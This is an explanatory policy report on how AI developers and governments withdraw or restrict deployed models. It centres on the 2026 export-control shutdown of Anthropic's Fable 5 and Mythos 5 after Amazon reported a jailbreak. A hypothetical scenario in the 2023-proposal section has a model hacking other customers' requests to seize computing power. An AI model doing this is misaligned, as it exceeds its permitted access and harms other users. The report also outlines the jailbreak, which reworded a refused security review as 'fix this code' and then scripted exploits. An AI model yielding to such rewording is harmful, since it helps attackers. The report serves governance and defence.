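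### Customers who remove the switch

The Pentagon has tried to prevent any AI supplier from restricting what it does. In January Hegseth ordered officials to include permission for "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services. He told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic.

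OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they might approve of one military operation and not another, but "you don't get to weigh in on that", according to a transcript quoted by Techdirt. Musk reportedly did nearly the opposite at Kherson. Techdirt objected that Altman's position leaves every such decision to Hegseth, who had just tried to ruin a company for asking for limits. A government that can punish its supplier for objecting may be no more careful than an executive acting alone.

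Contractors are also reducing their exposure. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Ukraine has had fewer options. Germany paid for Ukraine to use Eutelsat, a European satellite service, but Eutelsat had fewer than 1,000 terminals there in spring 2025, compared with tens of thousands from Starlink.

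Removing a supplier's control protects a customer from one person's bad judgement, but it also removes a safeguard. Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so it might not discover a dangerous fault in a model already installed on classified systems. If it did, it could not withdraw the model. It would have to warn the Pentagon and persuade officials to switch the model off, perhaps during a war in which they were relying on it.

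Even a developer that controls its service might hesitate to restrict a government customer. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It refused Hegseth's demands anyway, so the threat of punishment does not always make a developer comply. But Anthropic had been discussing those limits for months and had already decided what it would not accept. In an AI emergency, a developer could have only hours to decide whether to cut off a government that might treat the cutoff as sabotage.

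## Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, US officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw its newest model within hours because Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic kept the model available until a legal order arrived that evening, then withdrew it and a less restricted version from all customers. No other case comes as close to an AI emergency, although Anthropic and the officials disagree about how dangerous the flaw was.

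### The launch and Amazon's report

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to some members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use its models to find and repair software flaws. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers meant to stop it from helping hackers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection.

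Some security officials already distrusted Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report on the Glasswing programme. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, but Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecom company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to a source close to Anthropic, the developer quickly cut off a telecom company when the government asked.

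The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Export controls are laws that require government permission before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign places or people. Amazon's report may therefore have given some officials a reason to do what they already wanted.

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells its models. Amazon's researchers found prompts that got Fable 5 to give information it was supposed to withhold, and Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials suggested that he speak to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy added that he was also worried about the hacking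 abilities of other developers' models.

*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), published in Politico, gives another version, in which Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Both versions could be true, but Amazon declines to discuss the matter. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning.

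### A 90-minute deadline and a letter at 5:21 p.m.

Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross and others discussed the matter on Friday morning, then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Officials told Politico that he was unavailable because he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called that claim "absolutely false". A person close to the company said that officials first asked for him around noon and spoke to him within 75 minutes.

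Amodei joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials. He argued that the bypass was narrow and much less serious than a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards. The officials had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". They urged him to withdraw the model and work with the government on a fix. He asked for more time and information but promised nothing, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to Cai and Haslett.

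The letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. From then on, the company needed a licence to supply either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had taken both models offline by about 10 p.m.

The two sides describe the afternoon differently. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic replied that nobody had begged or even asked, and that the company had received only a 90-minute deadline with no details of the threat.

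The reported times are consistent with much of both accounts. Anthropic's source said the ultimatum came at 1 p.m., so the deadline passed at about 2:30, nearly three hours before the letter. The same source told Axios that Amodei and others spoke to officials after learning that export rules were coming. Officials may well have spent the afternoon urging Anthropic to cooperate, while Anthropic heard a demand backed by a threat. One official's claim that these talks had already lasted hours early on Friday is harder to confirm, since by Anthropic's account nobody asked for Amodei until noon.

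According to both accounts, officials wanted the models withdrawn before they had issued any legal order, and Anthropic did not withdraw them. The cutoff was therefore compelled, after the company had declined to act voluntarily. Amazon had dropped WikiLeaks within a day of a call from a senator's staff, but WikiLeaks was a minor customer that had signed up only days earlier, whereas officials were asking Anthropic to withdraw its best product in its first week on sale.

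### The best case for each side

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and now co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the government's case in a post the next day. He said he relied on conversations with people inside and outside government, so part of his account is second-hand. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had broken the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to repair them or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," he wrote (quoted in New Kerala, 2026). He said the government issued the order reluctantly and wanted to lift it as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem.

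Sacks's strongest point was that Anthropic was contradicting itself. It had called these hacking abilities too dangerous for public release, so the safety of Fable 5 depended on its safeguards. If a credible company reported that those safeguards had failed, a pause of a few days would do far less harm than a wave of attacks. Officials could not know that afternoon how far the bypass reached, and nobody can take back a hacking method once criminals have it.

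Semafor also reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. That report relied on one unnamed source, and Anthropic said officials never raised the matter in their talks about the jailbreak.

Anthropic's best argument was about evidence and procedure. It says officials gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The officials wanted it to withdraw a product with a very large number of users, but did not show why this bypass was worse than the narrow jailbreaks that affect every model. A company that obeyed such a demand would probably receive more of them.

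Anthropic did not object to government control in principle. Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Amodei had recently called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, based on outside assessment and with protection against political favouritism.

Anthropic had some reason to fear favouritism, since it was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the government had acted on objective security concerns, according to CyberScoop. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the earlier disputes.

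Anthropic's complaint that it had no details is weaker than it sounds. By the time the order came, Amazon had told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and Anthropic had apparently sent a research paper on the technique to an outside expert. It didn't know why the government thought the technique was so dangerous, but it knew roughly what the technique was. It could have moved Fable 5's users to an older model over the weekend while it checked. The government could have tried the same prompts on other companies' models before imposing a worldwide ban. Given what each side knew that Friday, it was reasonable to ask for a short voluntary pause, but the order was much broader than the evidence made public since then can justify.

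### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans

The export rules define a foreign person as a company incorporated abroad or an individual who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order also covered every destination outside the United States. To keep serving customers the order did not cover, Anthropic would have had to establish that each user was in the country and was a citizen or permanent resident.

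Anthropic could estimate a user's location from their internet address, although a virtual private network can disguise it. Nationality is much harder to establish. An American bank card or home address is weak evidence of it, because millions of foreigners live in the United States, and many of them hold American driving licences. Anthropic would have needed a passport, a naturalisation certificate or a permanent resident's card from each user, and some way to match the document to the person typing.

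Checking the nationality of business customers' users would have been harder still. One API key can serve thousands of employees, or an app whose users Anthropic never deals with. Those companies, and cloud resellers such as Amazon, would have had to check their own users and report the results reliably. After the shutdown, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

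The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had to exclude even its own foreign employees. The company said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and nobody could have built one that evening. It therefore had to go further than the order required.

Anthropic might have restored access for a few American customers within days, because some large companies already record their employees' nationality for work with other controlled technology. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It put more pressure on the government than a ban affecting only foreigners would have. But the difficulty of identifying foreign users is enough to explain the complete shutdown on the first night, even without a political motive.

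The government could have written a workable order. When it relaxed the controls two weeks later, it named the organisations that could use Mythos 5 and included their foreign employees, so nobody had to check each employee's nationality.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

The government's legal theory had four steps:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of certain goods, software and technology.
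2. The department can send one company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. The requirement starts at once, without public consultation.
3. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export".
4. Letting someone use a model over the internet counts as giving them the technology, even though the model weights never leave Anthropic's servers.

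The first three steps are established law, though Commerce had never used them this broadly. It usually sends "is informed" letters about chips or chip-making equipment for particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Lutnick relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown saw a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported abilities, but knew of no precedent for applying the military-intelligence rule to every foreigner in the world.

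The fourth step is the weakest. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and still has this advice on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

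Rozenshtein thought the government plausibly had authority, depending on what it was trying to control. The weights are clearly technology, but customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including people it might need to repair the flaw. The government has a stronger case for controlling the model's answers. The rules define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which could include an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon. Commerce could then defend the order's ban on all foreign access as a precaution, but only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disputed whether they could.

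Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. A deemed export requires a "release" that reveals the technology, and Commerce said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Someone who uses Fable 5 sees its answers but never its weights, design or source code. Commerce might reply that a foreign developer can collect enough answers to train an imitation, as Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from it with enough work. The essay argues there is no reason to treat a model's answers more strictly.

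The essay also rejects Rozenshtein's theory about answers, because the letter named the two models but no category of dangerous output. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he was considering what Commerce might argue. The essay's argument is stronger for the order Lutnick wrote. Rozenshtein's theory could still support a narrower order against specific kinds of answers, but Anthropic might have complied with such an order by adjusting its filters.

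Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict ordinary chatbot or API access. If he was right, Anthropic had no legal duty to cut off most of its customers. But few companies facing criminal penalties would rely on that reading with only a few hours to decide. The government got a worldwide shutdown without first having to defend a doubtful order in court.

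### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

Commerce never had to defend the order afterwards either. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American maker of litigation software, asked a federal court in Washington to strike the order down, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion, which had used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, argued among other things that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane. No judge ruled on the fourth step, so Commerce could try it again.

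Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June and requested answers by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether officials had given Anthropic the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when access could return. The department does not appear to have published a reply.

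Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, answered some similar questions at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global, he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's own assessment of the risk, and that it had needed no review by other departments. That is the usual practice for "is informed" letters. The four members had asked about a separate requirement for interagency review and public notice when Commerce identifies an emerging technology, and that question remains open.

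Kessler also said companies now knew that Commerce had "tools at our disposal" if they did not share new models with the government before release. A June executive order had asked them to share the models voluntarily. The effect on other developers may already have begun. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer released its newest models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. An order against one company can make informal pressure on its competitors much more effective.

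### What the jailbreak could do

Anthropic had sent the research paper to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

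Moussouris saw this as ordinary defensive work and thought the behaviour could not be removed without making the model worse at repairing software. She was campaigning to have the controls lifted, but she also sat on a Commerce Department advisory committee and had helped negotiate international export rules for hacking tools.

On 12 June, Anthropic described a few minor, previously known flaws. Its 30 June account was slightly less reassuring because it added that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which is closer to what an attacker needs.

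Anthropic also reported that much weaker models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found all the flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's tests. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. These results all come from Anthropic, which had much to gain from them, but other researchers with the paper could check them. They are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, though they do not show what the same trick could have got Fable 5 to do on harder code, where weaker models would fail.

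Britain's AI Security Institute had also made progress against the safeguards before the launch. It developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which cites Anthropic's documentation. The institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, yet OpenAI kept selling that model. This supports Anthropic's complaint of unequal treatment, though officials told Axios they regarded only models at Mythos's level as a national security threat.

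### The new classifier and the return on 1 July

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on Monday 15 June, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. The talks ended on Tuesday without agreement. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and that the remaining cases may yield information too vague to help an attacker. That figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the safeguards resist new ones.

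The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic has not said how many more. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer dangerous ones.

Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which had prompted the order. Kessler had pointed to the same centre when lawmakers asked who had assessed the risk.

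On 26 June a letter from Lutnick allowed named organisations to use Mythos 5 again but left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) opened by saying that Anthropic's most powerful "models" were back online on a limited basis, but the letter cleared only Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still working to restore access to it. The letter came two weeks after the original order, not one week after, as Mayer Brown stated. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls.

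| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | Selected Glasswing members |
| Night of 12 June to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Organisations on the government's list, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From 1 July | The public, at first through Anthropic's own services | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion on 30 June |

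### Customers abroad and people who defend networks

Foreign customers lost the models because of a dispute they had no part in. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. The immediate harm was probably modest, because the other Claude models kept working and few customers could have come to depend on Fable 5 in its first four days.

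The political harm was greater. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption and President Trump refused, according to Gizmodo. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau called the shutdown a "wake-up call" for countries that rely on foreign technology. The shutdown also undercut a government programme to promote American AI abroad. Former White House adviser Dean Ball told Axios that it showed the programme's strategy was "no longer relevant" to decision makers (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

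Network defenders lost a tool that Anthropic had built partly for them. Glasswing members had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws before attackers did, and for two weeks they had to rely on weaker models. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that attackers could use other models while American defenders went without the best one. The loss was real, though two weeks is a short time in a repair programme that takes months. Moussouris was still dissatisfied after Fable 5 returned, complaining in a July article for Luta Security of "trigger-happy guardrails" that got in defenders' way.

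### The jailbreak severity scale and Anthropic's other promises

When the controls ended, Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- Officials would get earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic's engineers helping them run tests.
- Anthropic would quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and join a planned federal clearinghouse for software flaws.
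- It would provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It would work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic also promised a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock and a public programme for submitting them. It began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, because the two sides had no agreed way to measure severity when they argued in June.

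The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic proposes to add up scores for four things: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can find it. Assessors may raise the resulting level but not lower it.

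A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have scored highly then, but would score zero today because every security scanner detects it.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the June jailbreak would probably also be a CJS-0. The scale therefore builds in Anthropic's side of the argument. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what adversaries can already do and controlling it because it has a dangerous ability at all. The first approach avoids pointless bans. The second is easier to apply and takes effect before an ability spreads, but it could cover nearly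 every leading model. Officials who prefer the second approach could accept every score on Anthropic's scale and still want the model withdrawn. The draft also doesn't specify who would settle disagreements over scores.

Anthropic also does not promise to withdraw a model at any severity level. For the most severe jailbreaks, it says it will start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. Mitigations could include a shutdown, at the company's discretion.

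Anthropic has kept some of these promises. It opened the reporting programme on HackerOne, a platform for disclosing security flaws. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, anyone can submit a jailbreak and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing and covers only hacking, not biological or chemical weapons. Most other developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes.

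The White House had launched the federal clearinghouse by mid-July, according to Luta Security. Anthropic published an early draft of the severity scale after Fable 5 returned to service and does not appear to have issued a final version. Outsiders can't easily tell how much early access or computing power the government has received, because most of that work happens in private.

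## What AI developers' emergency plans and the law now say

After the June shutdown, Anthropic had a draft scale for rating jailbreaks but no rule for when it would withdraw a model. Researchers had urged developers to write such rules almost three years earlier. The first full proposal, the 2023 paper *Deployment Corrections* by O'Brien and colleagues, adapted established practice for computer security incidents to AI models already in use.

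### The 2023 proposal for deployment corrections

The proposal covers five kinds of restriction, which a developer can combine:

1. Restrictions on users: block particular people or groups, or keep a list of approved users who retain access when everyone else loses it.
2. Limits on frequency: cap the number of prompts, users or applications.
3. Restrictions on capabilities: filter answers, limit how independently the model can act, or retrain it to remove a dangerous skill.
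4. Restrictions on use: ban high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from the web and other tools.
5. Shutdown: take the model off the market, cut power to the computers running it, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review approves.

The milder measures make it easier to act before the evidence is strong enough to justify a shutdown. A developer worried about biological weapons might filter certain answers, and one facing mass-produced propaganda might cap how many answers the model gives per hour.

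O'Brien and colleagues divide emergency response into four stages. During preparation, the developer identifies how its model could cause a catastrophe, sets thresholds for acting and names the people who decide. It also agrees on fallbacks with customers, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. During monitoring, it watches how people use the model and reports worrying cases to those decision-makers. During execution, it alerts the government and other developers, contains the harm, moves safety-critical customers to their fallbacks and repairs the fault. During recovery, it tests the repair, ideally with outside experts, before restoring service. The paper recommends an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure.

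In one of the paper's scenarios, a user asks a model to develop a universal antiviral drug, and the model hacks into other customers' requests to get more computing power. Many customers start to receive answers unrelated to their questions. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a short list of essential users, and by 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that a hack is under way. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader consults a written playbook and shuts the model down without asking anyone.

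This works only if the company has authorized a team leader in advance to switch off a major product. O'Brien and colleagues do not recommend who should hold that power, but they describe how other industries share or automate it. Any worker on Toyota's production line can stop the line, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when sensors detect a fault.

The paper also predicted that developers would hesitate, because a shutdown would reduce a developer's revenue, damage its reputation, possibly breach service contracts, and perhaps send customers to a less careful competitor. Open models might also soon catch up, which would reduce the benefit of a shutdown. A contract that guarantees a minimum level of service could lead a company to restore a dangerous model too early. The paper's suggested remedies include a mutual insurance pool, like those shipowners use, to cover part of a developer's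 losses, and contract terms that allow emergency restrictions.

### What developers have adopted since 2023

Developers have adopted the milder restrictions most readily. They ban accounts, filter answers and send some risky requests to older models. In September 2026 OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and it would initially reserve the strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This restriction works like the approved-user list in the 2023 proposal, but OpenAI applied it at launch instead of in an emergency.

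Developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have also agreed to warn each other about flaws in safeguards, unauthorised access to models and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how companies use the agreement in practice.

Written safety policies are now common too. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI model evaluator METR, lists twelve developers that have published one. But these policies are meant to keep the risks of developing and deploying models acceptable, and a company can have a good procedure for approving releases without having one for an emergency.

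The table compares the 2023 proposal with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). OpenAI's document summarises a more detailed incident response plan. Anthropic's policy mainly concerns decisions about developing and releasing models. Anthropic describes its response to safety incidents in a separate compliance framework, so a gap in its column means only that this policy does not cover that item.

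| | 2023 proposal | OpenAI's framework | Anthropic's scaling policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order a shutdown | People named in advance; each developer chooses them | Silent; "response teams" contain incidents | No emergency role; the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide on deployment |
| On what trigger | Thresholds set in advance, with room for judgement | Staff assess whether an event is an incident and how severe it is; silent on what would justify a shutdown | Not in this policy |
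| How fast | Automatically, where people would be too slow | Silent | Not in this policy |
| Who must be told | Government and industry partners immediately; safety-critical customers before others | Internal teams, and authorities within legal deadlines; silent on customers | Not in this policy |
| How service returns | After extensive testing, ideally with outsiders | Silent; promises long-term fixes and a review if needed | Not in this policy |

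xAI was more explicit about shutdown in its 2025 *Risk Management Framework*. The steps it listed against an imminent catastrophe included notifying law enforcement, revoking the accounts involved and temporarily shutting a system down completely. However, it presented these as steps it might take, which leaves the decision open. Google DeepMind and Meta concentrated on earlier decisions in their 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind aimed to inform governments if a model posed a serious public safety risk that it had not mitigated. Meta said it would stop developing a model if it rated the risk critical and could not reduce it.

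OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* omits who can order a shutdown and how customers would find out. Companies have some reason to keep the details of their emergency plans private, since an attacker who knew the exact thresholds could try to stay below them, but that doesn't explain these omissions. For ordinary releases, the framework does describe who decides. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. If the same process applies in an emergency, a security team that finds a dangerous fault at night may have to wake several people before it can act.

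In November 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its goal was to respond to incidents "in a rapid, coordinated way". In July 2026, its models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI reported in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The company deserves credit for admitting this, but the case shows that a developer can have an incident plan and still be slow to recognise an incident.

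### Anthropic ends its promise to pause unilaterally

The best-known promise to stop was in Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic (2026) announced a new version on 24 February 2026, which dropped the promise to pause even if competitors continued.

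Anthropic argued that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It now separates the measures it plans to take on its own from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

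Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. If it has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can already make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

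These promises may soon matter, because Anthropic said in a November 2026 securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. But Anthropic would find it hard to show a clear lead while OpenAI and Google are also developing leading models. One careless competitor is enough to cancel the other promise. Anthropic judges whether either situation applies.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that it considered reasonable. Mowshowitz still thought it better to break the commitments openly than silently later. GovAI was concerned that other developers would use the change as an excuse, but also saw value in a company being honest about the constraints it faces.

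In April, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It now says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where no commitment requires it. Under the policy, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its public mission, must also both approve any decision that the company justifies largely by the risks other developers pose anyway.

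The critics are right that outsiders can rely much less on a freedom to pause than on a promise to pause. Anthropic's argument about competitors is more convincing for a long pause in development than for a short withdrawal, because a competitor could make a lot of progress in six months but would gain little from a weekend without one Claude model. The old promise covered models whose safeguards were not ready, so it would not necessarily have determined what to do about a sudden failure in a model already on sale. Its removal matters for emergencies mainly because Anthropic has now said it will take competitors' behaviour into account.

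### Deadlines for reporting an incident

California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws requiring incident reporting, although New York's does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

| | Deadline for reporting | Who receives the report | Can an authority order a withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Transparency in Frontier AI Act | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | The Act gives no such power |
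| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | The state | The Act gives no such power |
| European Union, AI Act | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, the European Commission can require one |

Under the EU's code of practice, the deadline for a developer's first report depends on the type of harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. They can complete the report later.

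Most of these deadlines are too long for officials to take part in a decision that a developer has to make within hours. The California and New York laws also don't cover a broken safeguard that has not yet caused harm, so a discovery like Amazon's in June would not by itself require a report. Anthropic has promised to report serious jailbreaks to the federal government, which partly fills this gap, but the promise is voluntary and comes from only one company.

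California's law also requires the largest developers to publish how they respond to critical safety incidents and to follow their own frameworks, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic, which supported the law, argues that companies can no longer quietly abandon these practices when competition intensifies. However, a company can avoid much of this pressure by writing a vague framework. For example, California can hardly penalise OpenAI for shutting a model down too slowly if OpenAI never published a time limit.

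### Who can order a withdrawal

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine those that do not comply. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and the Act sets no emergency timetable. The power therefore seems better suited to dealing with a developer that refuses to fix a known problem than to a sudden crisis.

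The United States has no comparable law written for AI models. The Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's June withdrawal, relying on a legal theory that no court has tested. There was no published standard for how dangerous a model must be to justify such an order, or for what a developer must do to restore service.

The White House has since relied on voluntary commitments. Leading companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know the standards. Auditors could still help in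 an emergency if they test beforehand whether a company can carry out its plan.

Congress has not passed any of the major bills on frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Most measures in one of them, the SAFE AI Act, would not take effect for 18 months. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation that includes incident reports to the government. It would cover companies that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

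### Two developers withhold a discovery about encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so repairing a single program would not remove them. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

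Both companies told the US government before they told the public, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They also brought forward their own systems' move to the newer standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the companies made the public announcement in coordination with the government, after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

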